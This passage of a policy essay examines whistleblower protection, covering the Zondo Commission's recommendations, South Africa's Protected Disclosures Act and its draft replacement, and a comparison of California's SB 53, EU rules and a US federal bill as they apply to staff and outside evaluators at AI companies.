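According to *A critical analysis of the State Capture Commission recommendations to protect whistleblowers*, an article in the South African Law Journal, Zondo recommended that whistleblowers get the protections in the United Nations Convention against Corruption, which include relocation and hiding a witness's identity. He also recommended immunity from criminal and civil action over honest disclosures, and proposed that whistleblowers might receive a share of any money the state recovers with their help. Daily Maverick reported that he wanted his proposed anti-corruption agency to agree these rewards.

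In the bargaining model, a reward for reporting had to be enormous to compete with what a firm could offer. Giving whistleblowers a share of the recovered money makes such rewards affordable, because the wrongdoer pays. The Conversation sets out the objections that rewards could encourage a "lottery mindset" and that employees might wait for the corruption to grow before reporting it. Capping rewards and adding a bonus for early reports would reduce both problems.

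South Africa's main whistleblower law is still the Protected Disclosures Act of 2000. It protects workers from dismissal and other workplace reprisals, but it does not make retaliation by an employer a crime. President Ramaphosa promised a new bill in 2025 and again in February 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi, released a draft for comment in April. It had not become law by September, when Mncwabe (2026), in *A deadly silence*, blamed the delay on a lack of political will.

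South Africa's draft whistleblower bill would be a large improvement. SAnews' *Government moves to strengthen whistleblower protection with new Bill* (2026) reports that employers would have to prove that action against a whistleblower had nothing to do with the disclosure. Whistleblowers could also get witness protection before they testified. Bowmans' *South Africa* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that retaliation would carry up to 15 years in prison, that the law would cover relatives and colleagues, and that a retired judge would hear complaints.

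Two exceptions in the Protected Disclosures Bill could seriously weaken its protection of whistleblowers. A disclosure loses protection if the person intended to cause harm and harm resulted, which might apply to anyone who wanted a corrupt manager sent to prison. It also loses protection if its main purpose was to avoid disciplinary action, which would give employers a reason to start proceedings as soon as they suspected an employee was about to talk. *Civil society warns of gaps in new Protected Disclosures Bill* (Shomolekae, 2026) reports that the campaign group Outa also wants immediate emergency support.

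The reward proposed in the draft would rarely reach the people who expose capture. A court could award up to a quarter of a fine, but only after convicting an employer. ABB and SAP paid South Africa billions of rand in settlements, which apparently would not qualify. The draft also excludes public servants, so Deokaran could not have received a reward. In March 2026, a member of parliament introduced a separate bill that would base rewards on the money the state recovers, which is closer to what Zondo proposed. That bill also provides for private prosecution (Parliament of South Africa, 2026).

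### Whistleblowers at AI companies

AI staff are unlikely to need relocation, but they have a lot to lose. An engineer with $3 million in unsold shares and a confidentiality agreement may keep quiet about a falsified test even if nobody threatens them. The table compares California's SB 53, the European Union's rules and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025.

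| | SB 53 | EU law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, contractors' staff, shareholders and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
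| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it | The company or a public authority, and the public in some cases | Federal authorities, Congress, or people in the company who can act on it |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal costs | Compensation and interim relief, under national laws | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | Not passed |

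SB 53 protects the narrowest group of people. A safety researcher at Calder who knew that the company had hidden a test result from the government would probably qualify, but a salesperson who overheard the plan would not. California's general whistleblower law protects the salesperson only for reporting something illegal. The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so an attack on one hospital might not be enough. But large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and report back to them every month.

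European law lets whistleblowers go public if the authorities do not act in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent, which matters when the authority itself may be captured. The law's weakness is that it covers only disclosures about breaches of the law, whereas Grassley's federal bill would cover disclosures about a company that ignored a serious danger without breaking any rule. The bill has supporters in both parties, and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that protection for AI staff could win enough votes to override a veto. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the present Congress ends in January 2027.

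None of these laws is aimed at the government's own testers, but most federal employees already have protection for reporting a substantial danger or an abuse of authority, and they can take classified material to an inspector general. The National Security Agency decides which models the federal framework covers, and its staff come under a separate system with weaker protections.

The widest gap in whistleblower protection concerns outside evaluators. SB 53 does not cover the METR employees who work inside Anthropic, because Anthropic does not employ them. They may not count as contractors under the federal bill either, since METR takes no fee. The European directive is the broadest, because it also protects organisations connected with a whistleblower, but it may not apply to an evaluator working in San Francisco. Anthropic cannot dismiss a METR employee, but it can end METR's access, and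 neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly treats that as retaliation. A better law would cover anyone a developer has given access to its systems. If the developer withdrew that access after a critical report, it would have to prove that it had another reason, such as a leak.
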